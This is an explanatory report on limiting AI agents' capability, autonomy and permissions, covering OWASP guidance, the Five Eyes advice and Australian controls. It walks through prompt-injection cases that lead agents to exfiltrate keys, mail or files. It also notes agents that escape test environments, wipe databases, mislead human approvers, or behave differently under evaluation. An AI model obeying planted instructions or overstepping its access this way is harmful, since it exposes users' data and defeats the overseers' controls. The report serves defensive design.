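# Requirements to limit AI systems to the capability, autonomy and access their task needs

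## What least privilege means for AI, and what would make it enforceable

Least privilege is a rule of computer security under which a program or user holds only the permissions its job requires. A payroll program, for example, can read salary records but not the customer database. Security agencies, standards bodies and AI researchers now apply the rule to AI systems. Some of them extend it beyond permissions, so that the deployer (the organisation that uses a system, as distinct from the developer that builds it) should also limit how capable the system is and how far it acts without a human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes confining an autonomous agent to the minimum its current task needs and widening that scope only with explicit authorisation. Most texts of this kind are advisory, but some laws set similar limits that are binding,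 including US health privacy law, which long predates AI agents.

### A rule made for fixed programs

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles for guarding stored information against unauthorised use. One of them is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in *Principles*, a set of university course slides by Levchenko, 2017). Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse.

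Under fail-safe defaults, another principle on the same page, access is denied by default and the designer must justify granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder also used the term "prescript" for a rule someone must follow before getting access, which gives a human an occasion to judge whether the access is needed. Much of the current argument about justifying an AI system's access is already in their paper.

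Least privilege requires someone to define the task, which is usually possible for conventional software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Android app, which generally does a fixed set of things. The developer picks permissions from a list and shows them to the user at installation. An analyst can read the code that will run to check whether each permission is necessary for a stated function.

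Firms already fell short of least privilege with human staff. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes that they settled for permissions by role because no one could change a person's permissions for every task. As a result, an accountant has, on any given day, all the access that accountants need over a year.

### What an agent does with a tool

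An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a database or sends an email. A permission is what a tool or account may read, change or delete. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide for developers describes tool calling in five steps. The deployer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model sends back a request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a request to issue a refund for a given order. The application runs the corresponding code, then returns the output to the model, which either answers or requests another call.

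The model never touches the refund system. It writes a request, and the deployer's software carries it out or refuses. This is the main reason to think limits on agents are enforceable, because the limit can sit in ordinary code outside the model and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Such a limit can be as narrow as a single order. OpenAI advises developers to leave the order number out of the refund tool's arguments if the application already knows it, and let the code supply it. OpenAI suggests this to spare the model work, but it also means the agent can use that tool to refund only the order at hand.

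Knowing what the software should refuse is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a programmer asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The minimum permissions therefore depend on each request and can't be set before it is made. Wiping the agent's memory and working out new permissions for each request would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned so far. Updating the permissions midway would mean changing them while the agent's working memory contains text from strangers.

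A fixed permission set wide enough for every task an agent might get will exceed what any one task needs, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out. The paper cites a test that suggests agents will not correct for the excess themselves. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

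*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* is more hopeful, arguing that software can compute an agent's permissions when a task is assigned because the task, unlike an employee's, arrives as machine-readable text. It also argues that an agent, however clever, cannot misuse a credential it never received. This seems right, provided the agent has no other route to the credential. The claim about computing permissions is disputed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it can be ambiguous which permissions each part of a request needs, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than the user intended.

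### How a surplus permission turns into damage

Prompt injection is text planted in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve an interview, and the model does so. Older injection attacks on databases can be properly fixed because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, including both the instructions and the CV, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection.

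If the attack cannot be ruled out, the aim becomes to limit what the attacker can reach. David C describes the worst case as whatever could happen if the attacker were given the agent's tools directly. If a CV scorer can only return a score, the worst result is a wasted interview. If it can also access the company's mailbox, the hidden line in the CV can be used to target the mail.

The recorded attacks follow this pattern fairly closely. In one that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, someone hid instructions in a code file read by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent followed them, opened a file of secret keys, and sent the keys out through `ping`, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but mistakenly allowed `ping` without it. The agent did not routinely need to run `ping`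 with arbitrary arguments. In another case, Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, had a tool for exposing network ports, meant for testing. A malicious web page got Devin to put its whole file system on a local web server and then use the tool to open that server to the internet.

The paper classes six of the 11 attacks it collects as violations of least privilege. That share doesn't measure how common such violations are, because the cases were picked to show variety. The other five are a caution that least privilege reduces the damage but may not eliminate it. In one, ChatGPT's memory feature stored planted instructions and kept leaking the user's conversations, which the paper classes as a failure to control where information flows. More generally, an agent that answers customer email must be able to read and send email, and those two permissions are enough to leak information.

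David C relays a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the access one would give a stranger. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, similarly endorses running unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting their network access, and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of reach. In the incident he was discussing, an automatic approval filter let an agent start a malicious process and then blocked the command meant to stop it. This is a reason to withhold access rather than have software judge each action.

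### Capability, autonomy and permissions

A deployer can separately limit an AI agent's capability, autonomy and action-space. Capability is how well the model performs. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without human approval. The action-space is every action the agent can take, as set by its tools and permissions.

For example, a retailer might use an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent runs on a mid-range model. It can read the order a customer is writing about and issue refunds of up to $50, and a clerk approves each refund.

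- If the retailer swaps in the strongest model on the market and keeps the clerk and the tools, only capability has changed.
- If it keeps the model and the tools but dismisses the clerk, only autonomy has changed. A wrong refund now goes through.
- If it keeps the model and the clerk but lets the agent read every customer's orders, only permissions have changed, and a planted instruction has much more to find.

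Unlike more autonomy or access, more capability can either raise or lower risk. A stronger model may find uses for its tools that nobody foresaw, but it may also make fewer mistakes with them. A rule to prefer the least capable sufficient model (the weakest available one that still does the task to the required standard) has to account for this, and for the difficulty of measuring whether a model is sufficient.

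Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability and access. A developer can change how much the user takes part while keeping the same model, tools and surroundings. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised, while one with many tools stops to consult its user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. A user can turn off approval prompts in every sandbox mode, including one where Codex can only read files.

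Capability, autonomy and access are not fully independent, though. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for use inside ExxonMobil that grades an agent's capability and its permitted autonomy on separate five-step scales. An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can be given. For example, an agent that can reason, plan and call tools to complete tasks that people define may at most act under supervision. The company chooses the level of autonomy within that limit, and gives particular weight to whether a mistake can be undone. A coding agent's changes can be rolled back, while commands to a chemical process cannot.

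Writers use the key terms inconsistently. Saltzer and Schroeder used "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket granting access to an object, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still refers to scoping an agent's capabilities when much of what it means is permissions. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for what an agent's tools let it do, whereas the security foundation OWASP uses "least agency" to mean granting only the autonomy a bounded task requires.

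### Advice, paperwork and the lesser option

"Should use no more access than necessary" can express three quite different levels of obligation. Suppose the retailer has let its agent read every customer's orders, although each complaint concerns only one customer.

If least privilege is only advice, the retailer may ignore it. If it is a duty to document a justification, the retailer must write down why the agent needs the whole database, and is in breach if it has no such record. A weak reason, such as "Access by single order would have taken three weeks of engineering", may be enough unless someone has the power to reject it. If it is a duty to choose the lesser option, the retailer is in breach if it gives the agent the whole database when access to one order would have been enough, even if it documented its reasons well.

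The last of these is by far the strongest and the hardest to apply, because someone has to establish what would have happened under a narrower setting. For permissions, a tester can often remove one and see whether the task still gets done. For models, it means testing weaker ones. For autonomy, strict necessity is nearly unworkable, because a human could approve almost any step of almost any task. Unless cost and delay count, the agent could never act alone. Any workable version of the duty therefore needs a standard for reasonable cost and delay, and most of deployers' arguments will be about that standard.

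A duty to document still has some value, because it forces someone to ask the question and leaves a record that others can later hold against the deployer. The ExxonMobil scheme is a private version of this duty. Zheng and colleagues reserve the two highest grades of autonomy for cases with much stronger justification and safeguards, and they require the redesign of any application whose risk stays unacceptable even at the lowest grade. But the company sets these rules for itself, and nothing in the scheme lets an outsider enforce them.

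### Four questions for any such rule

Whether a limit is enforceable depends on whom it binds, what they must justify, who checks and on what evidence, and what happens if they breach it. The same questions apply to a voluntary framework, a privacy regulation and a negligence claim.

Several parties share control of an AI system, so it is not obvious whom a least-privilege requirement binds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns developers the job of tying permissions to the current task. Deployers fit the scope to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms supply the isolated environments. A rule that binds only deployers may require a configuration option that the product they bought does not have.

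They may have to justify an agent's access broadly or in detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five levels at which least privilege has to hold: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the agent passes to it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent delegates to any sub-agent. The retailer could justify its list of tools and still fail on arguments if the refund tool accepted any amount.

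Evidence is the weak point in enforcement. A checker can easily inspect an agent's settings, but these do not show what the agent did, and the logs may not exist. OpenAI, for instance, ships Codex with the export of activity records switched off, so a deployer has to turn it on before there is a trail to examine. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds no standard way of classifying or measuring autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure something else. Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party body issue certificates of autonomy, which would at least give a checker something to ask for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also finds no agreed criteria for judging permission controls, and recommends counting wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden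 on users as well as the attacks prevented.

Breaching a least-privilege requirement may have no consequences, or it may lead to a refused deployment, a lost contract, fines or damages. When a consequence can be imposed matters as much as how severe it is. A regulator or a customer with audit rights can act on excess access before it causes harm, but a claim for damages generally has to wait until someone has been harmed.

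## OWASP's guidance on excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation whose online community writes free guidance on software security. Microsoft notes that many companies now use OWASP's "Top 10" lists of common risks as a baseline in their security programmes. OWASP's first Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), from 2023, already included "excessive agency". OWASP uses this term for a system that has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

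### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the fault as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. Prompt injection is one trigger. Another is a model that makes things up, or simply performs badly, so the fault can do harm without any attacker. OWASP traces it to one or more of three root causes:

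- Excessive functionality means that a tool (OWASP says "extension") can do things the application doesn't need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents might install a third-party extension that can also change and delete them. A plugin that someone tried out during development and forgot to remove also counts.
- Excessive permissions means that the account a tool logs in with has too many rights on the system behind it. For example, a tool for reading data might connect to a database under an identity that can also insert, update and delete records.
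- Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without a check, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking.

A tool's functionality depends on its code, and its permissions depend on the account it uses. A tool without a delete function can't delete anything, even when it uses an administrator's account, and a read-only account blocks deletion even if the tool has that function. Either limit would prevent deletion if it always held, and having both protects against a mistake in one.

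OWASP does not list model capability among the root causes of excessive agency. If anything, its warning about poorly performing models is a reason to avoid weak ones, which complicates any rule to use the least capable model that is sufficient for a task.

### Eight mitigations and one mailbox

OWASP illustrates excessive agency with a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing planted instructions. The assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and using the plugin's send function to forward it to the attacker.

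OWASP lists eight preventive measures and applies three of them to this example: a plugin that only reads mail, a read-only login, and a requirement that the user press "send". The other five also affect the attack, though some only slightly.

1. Offer the agent only the extensions it needs. The assistant needs its mail extension, so this doesn't stop the attack as described, but it can close other exits. If the assistant could also fetch web pages, the attacker could have it put stolen text into a web address and request that page.
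2. Remove unneeded functions from each extension. With a plugin that only reads mail, the agent has no send function to call.
3. Avoid open-ended extensions, such as one that runs any shell command. An agent with a shell could get data out without a send function, which would undo the previous measure.
4. Minimise the extension's permissions on other systems. Here the assistant logs in through OAuth, a standard way for users to give an application limited access to an account, and asks only to read. The mail service then refuses any attempt to send. This works even if the developer can't edit the plugin.
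5. Run each extension under the identity of the user it is serving. The agent can still rob this user, but it can search only this user's mail. With a shared administrator account, one planted email could expose the whole company's.
6. Require a human to approve high-impact actions. The agent drafts the message to the attacker, and the theft fails if the user reads the draft before pressing "send".
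7. Have the receiving system check every request against policy, so that the model never decides what it may do. OWASP calls this complete mediation, which is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. A mail server could, for instance, refuse to let the assistant write to addresses outside the company.
8. Sanitise what goes into the model and what comes out. This is the only measure that might remove the planted instructions before the model reads them. It is also the least dependable, if David C is right that no one may ever fully fix prompt injection.

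OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that won't prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage it causes. For example, a limit of ten messages an hour would slow the theft of a whole mailbox but wouldn't stop a single message containing a password.

Most of these measures let the agent search the inbox, because reading mail is its job, but aim to stop it from sending data out. A read-only assistant may still leak data through the summary it writes. Some programs automatically load images that a model's output refers to, so a planted instruction could make the model hide stolen text in an image's address. OWASP covers this under a separate entry, improper output handling, which it extended to such automatic loading in 2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

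OWASP's mailbox example is also an easy case because the assistant never needs to send mail. If an assistant has to answer mail, its developer cannot remove the send function or use a read-only login, and is left mainly with approval, policy checks and filtering. OWASP repeatedly tells developers to keep to the "minimum necessary" but gives no method for finding it. The minimum is obvious in its example of a shopping agent that only needs to read a table of products, but much less obvious for an assistant that takes whatever request comes next.

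### Least agency

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper as chatbots developed into agents that plan and act. The LLM list now covers models as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models as actors that have tools and memory and affect other systems. Many deployments fall under both lists.

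OWASP introduced least agency in the new list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as the minimum autonomy for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. ThreatLocker's description also covers whether a task needs an agent at all, while TechRepublic's presupposes an agent and limits how far it acts alone.

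Summarizing mail probably doesn't require an agent. An ordinary program can fetch each new email, pass it to the model once and display the text that comes back. The model never chooses a tool, so an instruction planted in an email may spoil a summary but can't start a search of the inbox. Avoiding unnecessary agents seems the most useful part of least agency, because someone can work out in advance which permissions a program with fixed steps needs, as Saltzer and Schroeder assumed. It helps less when an agent is used because nobody can write down the steps beforehand.

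For tasks that do need an agent, the list has an entry on tool misuse. Resilient Cyber explains that it covers agents that stay within their authorised privileges but use their tools unsafely, for example by deleting data or overusing a paid service. The entry extends the excessive-agency measures to multi-step work, where agents chain tools and delegate to other agents, as Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* points out. OWASP asks developers to write a least-privilege profile for each tool, setting its scope, its maximum rate of use and where it may send data. This makes the rate limit part of the tool's privileges, whereas the LLM list treats it as a way to limit damage.

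Another entry covers cases where an agent's confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. Requiring the user to press "send" is therefore a weaker safeguard than the mailbox example suggests, especially if the agent also explains why the message should go out.

### The 2026 ranking

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM list on 3 August 2026. Excessive agency is now third, up from sixth in the 2025 edition and eighth in 2023, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Invicti calls this the biggest climb on the list, but unbounded consumption (attackers running up a system's computing costs) rose four places, from tenth to sixth.

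Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, its co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company. The team built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to sort. The community vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders gave the data less weight because they didn't want one noisy year to overrule hundreds of practitioners, but it can still move an entry by a tier where it differs widely from the vote.

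The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, meaning false output that a person or another program relies on. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and finished seventh. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. The vote and the data agreed on excessive agency, so its rise looks better founded than most. Michael Bargury of Zenity, an agent security company, said in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that they agreed most clearly on this entry. Invicti makes the same claim but also describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry with full agreement, so it is hard to tell how close the match on excessive agency was.

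Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count of prompt injection incidents: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would look the same if attacks were rare or if victims never noticed them. OWASP also takes the low count for injection as a sign of good defence and the high count for misinformation as a sign of danger. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, the data is a weaker check on the vote than it first appears.

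Some of the gap could come from how cases are labelled. The mailbox attack can be classified as prompt injection based on its cause, excessive agency based on the unneeded send function, or sensitive information disclosure based on its result. How a classifier sorts such cases affects the counts for all three categories.

Reported incidents are decent evidence that excessive agency causes real damage, but they don't establish how much. They also can't show how common excessive agency is, because nobody knows how many agents have surplus access and have caused no trouble. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published software, so they will rarely include a case where a retailer gave its own agent too much access, even if something went wrong. The incident counts don't show how much harm any of the eight mitigations would have prevented, either.

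Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it leaves a company less secure. But an agent that can rewrite its own defences can also weaken them when an attacker fools it. Maccherone also argues that no one can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh on every run. That is a fair objection to listing every permitted action, but a read-only login works without anyone predicting what the agent will do.

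The new edition moves further towards limits outside the model. According to Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing tools, OWASP now advises developers to keep credentials and the power to make changes in trusted code, and to send privileged calls through a policy engine. This engine is ordinary rule-following software that rechecks the agent's intent and arguments at the moment of action.

### How a voluntary list gains force

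OWASP's guidance is not binding and is mainly for developers, who choose the extensions and write their functions. A deployer that buys a finished assistant can often limit what its login can access or switch off a connector, but usually can't remove a function from the vendor's code.

A developer who follows the advice must be able to justify every extension, function and permission as necessary, but the 2025 entry doesn't ask for that justification in writing. OWASP assigns no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for ignoring the advice. An outsider with access could still check a good deal, because tool lists, database rights and OAuth scopes are readable settings. Logs would show whether the agent stayed within those settings, and OWASP recommends logging, though only to limit damage.

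Respan reports that auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, although the documents have no legal effect, and that procurement questionnaires, audit findings and companies' internal engineering standards cite them. Suppose the retailer buys its complaints agent from a vendor and asks in a questionnaire whether the product addresses excessive agency. If the vendor says yes and the contract makes that answer a warranty, a permission the agent doesn't need can become a breach of contract. The contract also has to name the edition of OWASP's list, because "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026. A clause that gives only the number may now refer to the wrong risk.

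Google also gives OWASP's advice to app developers, in *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* on its Android Developers site. In September 2026, OWASP released a crosswalk for auditors that links 51 AI vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established security and compliance frameworks, according to its *Resources Library*. A company that already has to meet one of those frameworks can then treat an over-privileged agent as a failure to comply with it. The crosswalk creates no new obligation, though, and an auditor may interpret the underlying control differently.

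The link to regulators is looser. Regulators and national cybersecurity agencies reviewed the agentic list before publication, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, but reviewing a draft does not commit them to enforcing it. A regulator can cite the list as evidence that a company should have known about a risk, but it would still need a legal duty from another source. Technical standards are another possible route. OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate project with a control named "least model privilege", claims that its work feeds directly into standards for the EU's AI Act. A control included in such a standard would carry more weight than an entry in a Top 10.

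### The Agent Control Standard

In September 2026 OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a specification for controlling agents while they run. Zenity developed the standard, which was released in May 2026 as version 0.1.0 under an open-source licence, according to Fogel (2026) of Pillar, one of the founding contributors. Zenity's Bargury co-created it. His colleague Rock Lambros helps coordinate it and also co-leads the 2026 LLM list, so people from one vendor have helped shape both the account of the problem and a proposed remedy.

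The specification described in OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose "hooks", which are points in an agent's run where other software can step in, and how policies work through them. For instance, before the mailbox assistant sends a message, the platform could pass the recipient and the text to a policy checker, which could refuse. That would be complete mediation inside the agent platform, useful where the mail service has no fine-grained rules of its own. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* (2026) lists the standard's three layers as Instrument, Trace and Inspect. They cover policy enforcement, a trace of what the agent does, and an up-to-date inventory of agents.

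The trace may matter as much for enforcement as the power to refuse, because it gives an auditor evidence of what an agent did as well as what its settings allowed. A common format would also let a buyer write one policy and require every vendor's agent to follow it. This depends on platforms building in the hooks, and they may not all choose the same design. Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials as OWASP's Agent Control Standard. The OWASP standard is also young, and in a roadmap found in a copy of its code repository, a working agent that supports denying and modifying actions is planned for a later version.

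The standard provides a way to enforce a policy but leaves the policy's content to the deployer. The retailer could adopt the whole standard and still write a policy that lets its agent read every customer's orders.

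## The Five Eyes guidance on adopting AI agents

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from these countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, their joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and one agency each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts over 100 recommendations and describes the advice as the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically on agents. The agencies want strict least privilege and ask organisations to consider whether a task needs an agent at all.

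### A procurement agent with too much access

The agencies give a hypothetical example of excess access. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors on its own. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at launch.

Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without question. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The organisation is slow to notice because the audit logs show a trusted agent performing every action under its own identity, which looks legitimate.

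The agencies don't explain how a minor tool leads to the payment system, but elsewhere they warn that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. For example, a compromised tool for looking up vendors' addresses could return an address followed by a false notice that the vendor has new bank details. The tool doesn't need permission to access payments if the agent reading its output has it, so rating a tool by its own permissions understates the danger.

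The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend measures that could break this chain at several points. The organisation could give the agent access only to the files its purchases involve and issue payment credentials only when a payment is due. A central policy service could check each request as it arrives rather than rely on a decision made at launch. A person could approve every high-impact action.

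The agencies also want to stop agents from writing to their own logs, but that wouldn't help here, because the log accurately records that the agent approved the payment. Their advice to log what each tool returned is more useful, since an investigator could then trace the payment back to the false bank details.

### The confused deputy and scope creep

The agencies call this attack a "confused deputy" pattern, in which someone with less authority tricks a trusted program into using its powers on their behalf. Here, an attacker who can't approve payments gets the agent to do it, because the agent doesn't check whose instructions it is following.

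In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to the files on company devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

OWASP's advice to run each tool under its user's identity would stop an insider from using an agent to delete firewall logs that the insider has no right to delete. In September 2026, Australia added a stricter control to its Information Security Manual (ISM), a government catalogue of security controls. The control, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), limits each tool call to what both the user's permissions and the agent's authorisation for the current task allow. Even an IT administrator who may delete the logs couldn't get the agent to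 do it during a patching job if the agent's authorisation covered only patches.

The rule is less useful for the procurement agent, which runs on its own and so may have no user whose permissions could limit it. In that case, only the task limits the agent, and if the task is "pay vendors", a payment to the wrong account may fall within it.

The agencies use "scope creep" for agents that end up with more access than their function needs, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. The term is a little loose, since the bot may have had too much access from the start. The procurement agent's permissions don't grow either, but more agents come to rely on it, so one compromise can do more damage. A review of its permissions would catch the original excess but miss the growing reliance, so the reviewer also needs to know which systems act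 on the agent's output.

### Whether to use an agent at all

For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider "a full spectrum of solutions" where possible. Reducing or eliminating low-value processes is one option, and may carry less risk than using an agent. For example, if a procurement agent would spend most of its time approving stationery orders, the organisation could stop requiring approval for them instead of deploying an agent that could be attacked and whose permissions would need limiting.

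The agencies call for only a light comparison of alternatives. They ask organisations to consider the alternatives, but don't tell them to choose the one with the lowest risk or how to weigh risk against cost. An organisation that briefly considered a fixed script and chose an agent because it was quicker to set up would have followed this advice. The advice also covers only repetitive tasks. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises the message as using agents only where strictly necessary, which is stronger than what the agencies wrote.

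The agencies don't ask anyone to write the comparison down, either. They recommend many other records, including activity logs, a registry of agents and policies that assign ownership of the risk. An auditor could use these to establish what the procurement agent can do, what it did and who is accountable for it, but not why the organisation thought the agent needed access to every contract.

The agencies also give no rule on choosing a model. They advise developers to test agents with different models, tools and levels of autonomy. Such tests could provide evidence for choosing a weaker model, but the agencies don't recommend doing so.

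An incident in July 2026 makes this omission look more serious. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models went beyond their intended environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI was testing the models' maximum hacking ability and had deliberately left some safeguards off, so this was far from normal use. But it suggests that access limits that contain one model may not contain a stronger one. The directorate responded with advice on permissions, isolation and monitoring, but didn't suggest preferring weaker models.

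### Widening access in stages

The agencies recommend that organisations start an agent with little access and autonomy and increase both in phases. A procurement agent might at first only read quotes and draft orders. Later it might place orders that a clerk has approved, and then place small orders without approval. The organisation would use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen the agent's scope and when to narrow it after failures.

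Staged deployment limits the damage an agent can do while an organisation is still learning how it behaves. Good performance at one stage is evidence that the agent is reliable, but it doesn't show that the agent needs more access. An agent that has drafted orders perfectly for six months still has no need to read unrelated contracts. The agencies separately advise limiting privileges to the minimum the task requires. A deployer can combine the two pieces of advice by setting the upper limit on access according to the task, and using evaluations to decide how quickly to expand access towards that limit. A deployer who followed only the advice on staging could approve every expansion and still give the agent more access than its task needs.

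Evaluation is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If an agent handles 300 orders without an error, its true error rate on similar orders could still be nearly 1%, and an attacker will try to send something different. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They recommend red teaming, in which testers attack the agent, and this seems a better basis for widening access than a clean record on routine work.

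### Low-risk tasks in critical sectors

In their introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open it by acknowledging that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". CISA (2026) also described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments when it released the guidance.

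Neither text names a specific deployment, so it is hard to know how often deployments conflict with the advice. An agent that sorts routine maintenance reports at a power company could be doing low-risk work in a critical sector. An agent's work is much harder to call low-risk if a mission-critical capability depends on it.

The agencies are not entirely consistent about how strictly they would keep agents out of high-stakes work. For high-stakes actions, they recommend agreement among several agents plus human approval, which suggests that agents may sometimes do such work. This control could instead be a safeguard, since the agencies also want to prevent agents from moving into higher-risk activities on their own. But in their conclusion they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow.

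The Australian Signals Directorate likewise advised organisations in July to start with lower-risk uses before expanding autonomy, privileges and scope. It also said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. An agent defending a network would probably need to read sensitive security data. "Only low-risk tasks" therefore makes more sense as advice on where to start than as a permanent ban on sensitive tasks, which would exclude much of this defensive use.

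Deciding what counts as low-risk is also difficult. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which leaves the judgement to the party that wants to use the agent. Risk also depends on access as well as on the task. ITPro cites PocketOS, a startup whose production database an AI agent wiped in nine seconds. The same task would have carried much less risk if the agent had been unable to delete that database. But approving payments is hardly low-risk or non-sensitive whatever the agent's permissions, so by the agencies' own advice, the organisation in their procurement scenario shouldn't have given an agent that job.

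### Whom the guidance binds

The guidance is not binding. It addresses developers, vendors and operators, and marks which recommendations are most relevant to each. For example, it recommends that developers build each agent with its own verifiable identity and that operators keep the agent's privileges to a minimum. This helps buyers see what to demand from vendors, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to justify an agent's access to anyone else.

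Organisations mostly check their own compliance, although the agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures. There is no penalty for ignoring the advice, and the agencies disclaim liability for any loss from relying on it.

### What governments have made compulsory

The American and New Zealand releases, and the edition that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published in July, make recommendations but don't require anyone to adopt them. Other rules in those countries may still require similar limits.

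Australia has added to its own rules since May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) introduced an ISM control that restricts agents to the minimum tools, functions and permissions their intended purpose requires. It also strengthened an existing control on human approval. Organisations previously had to configure AI applications to flag actions they had defined as risky. The control now requires approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. Some of the manual's relevant controls, including one on fine-grained permissions for AI applications, date from December 2025 and so were not based on the Five Eyes text.

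Another new control calls for a register listing each agent's business purpose alongside its tools, permissions and data sources. An auditor could see that the procurement agent is meant to buy supplies but can read every contract, and ask why it has that access. This only partly fills the gap in the Five Eyes guidance, because the organisation still doesn't have to record a reason for each permission.

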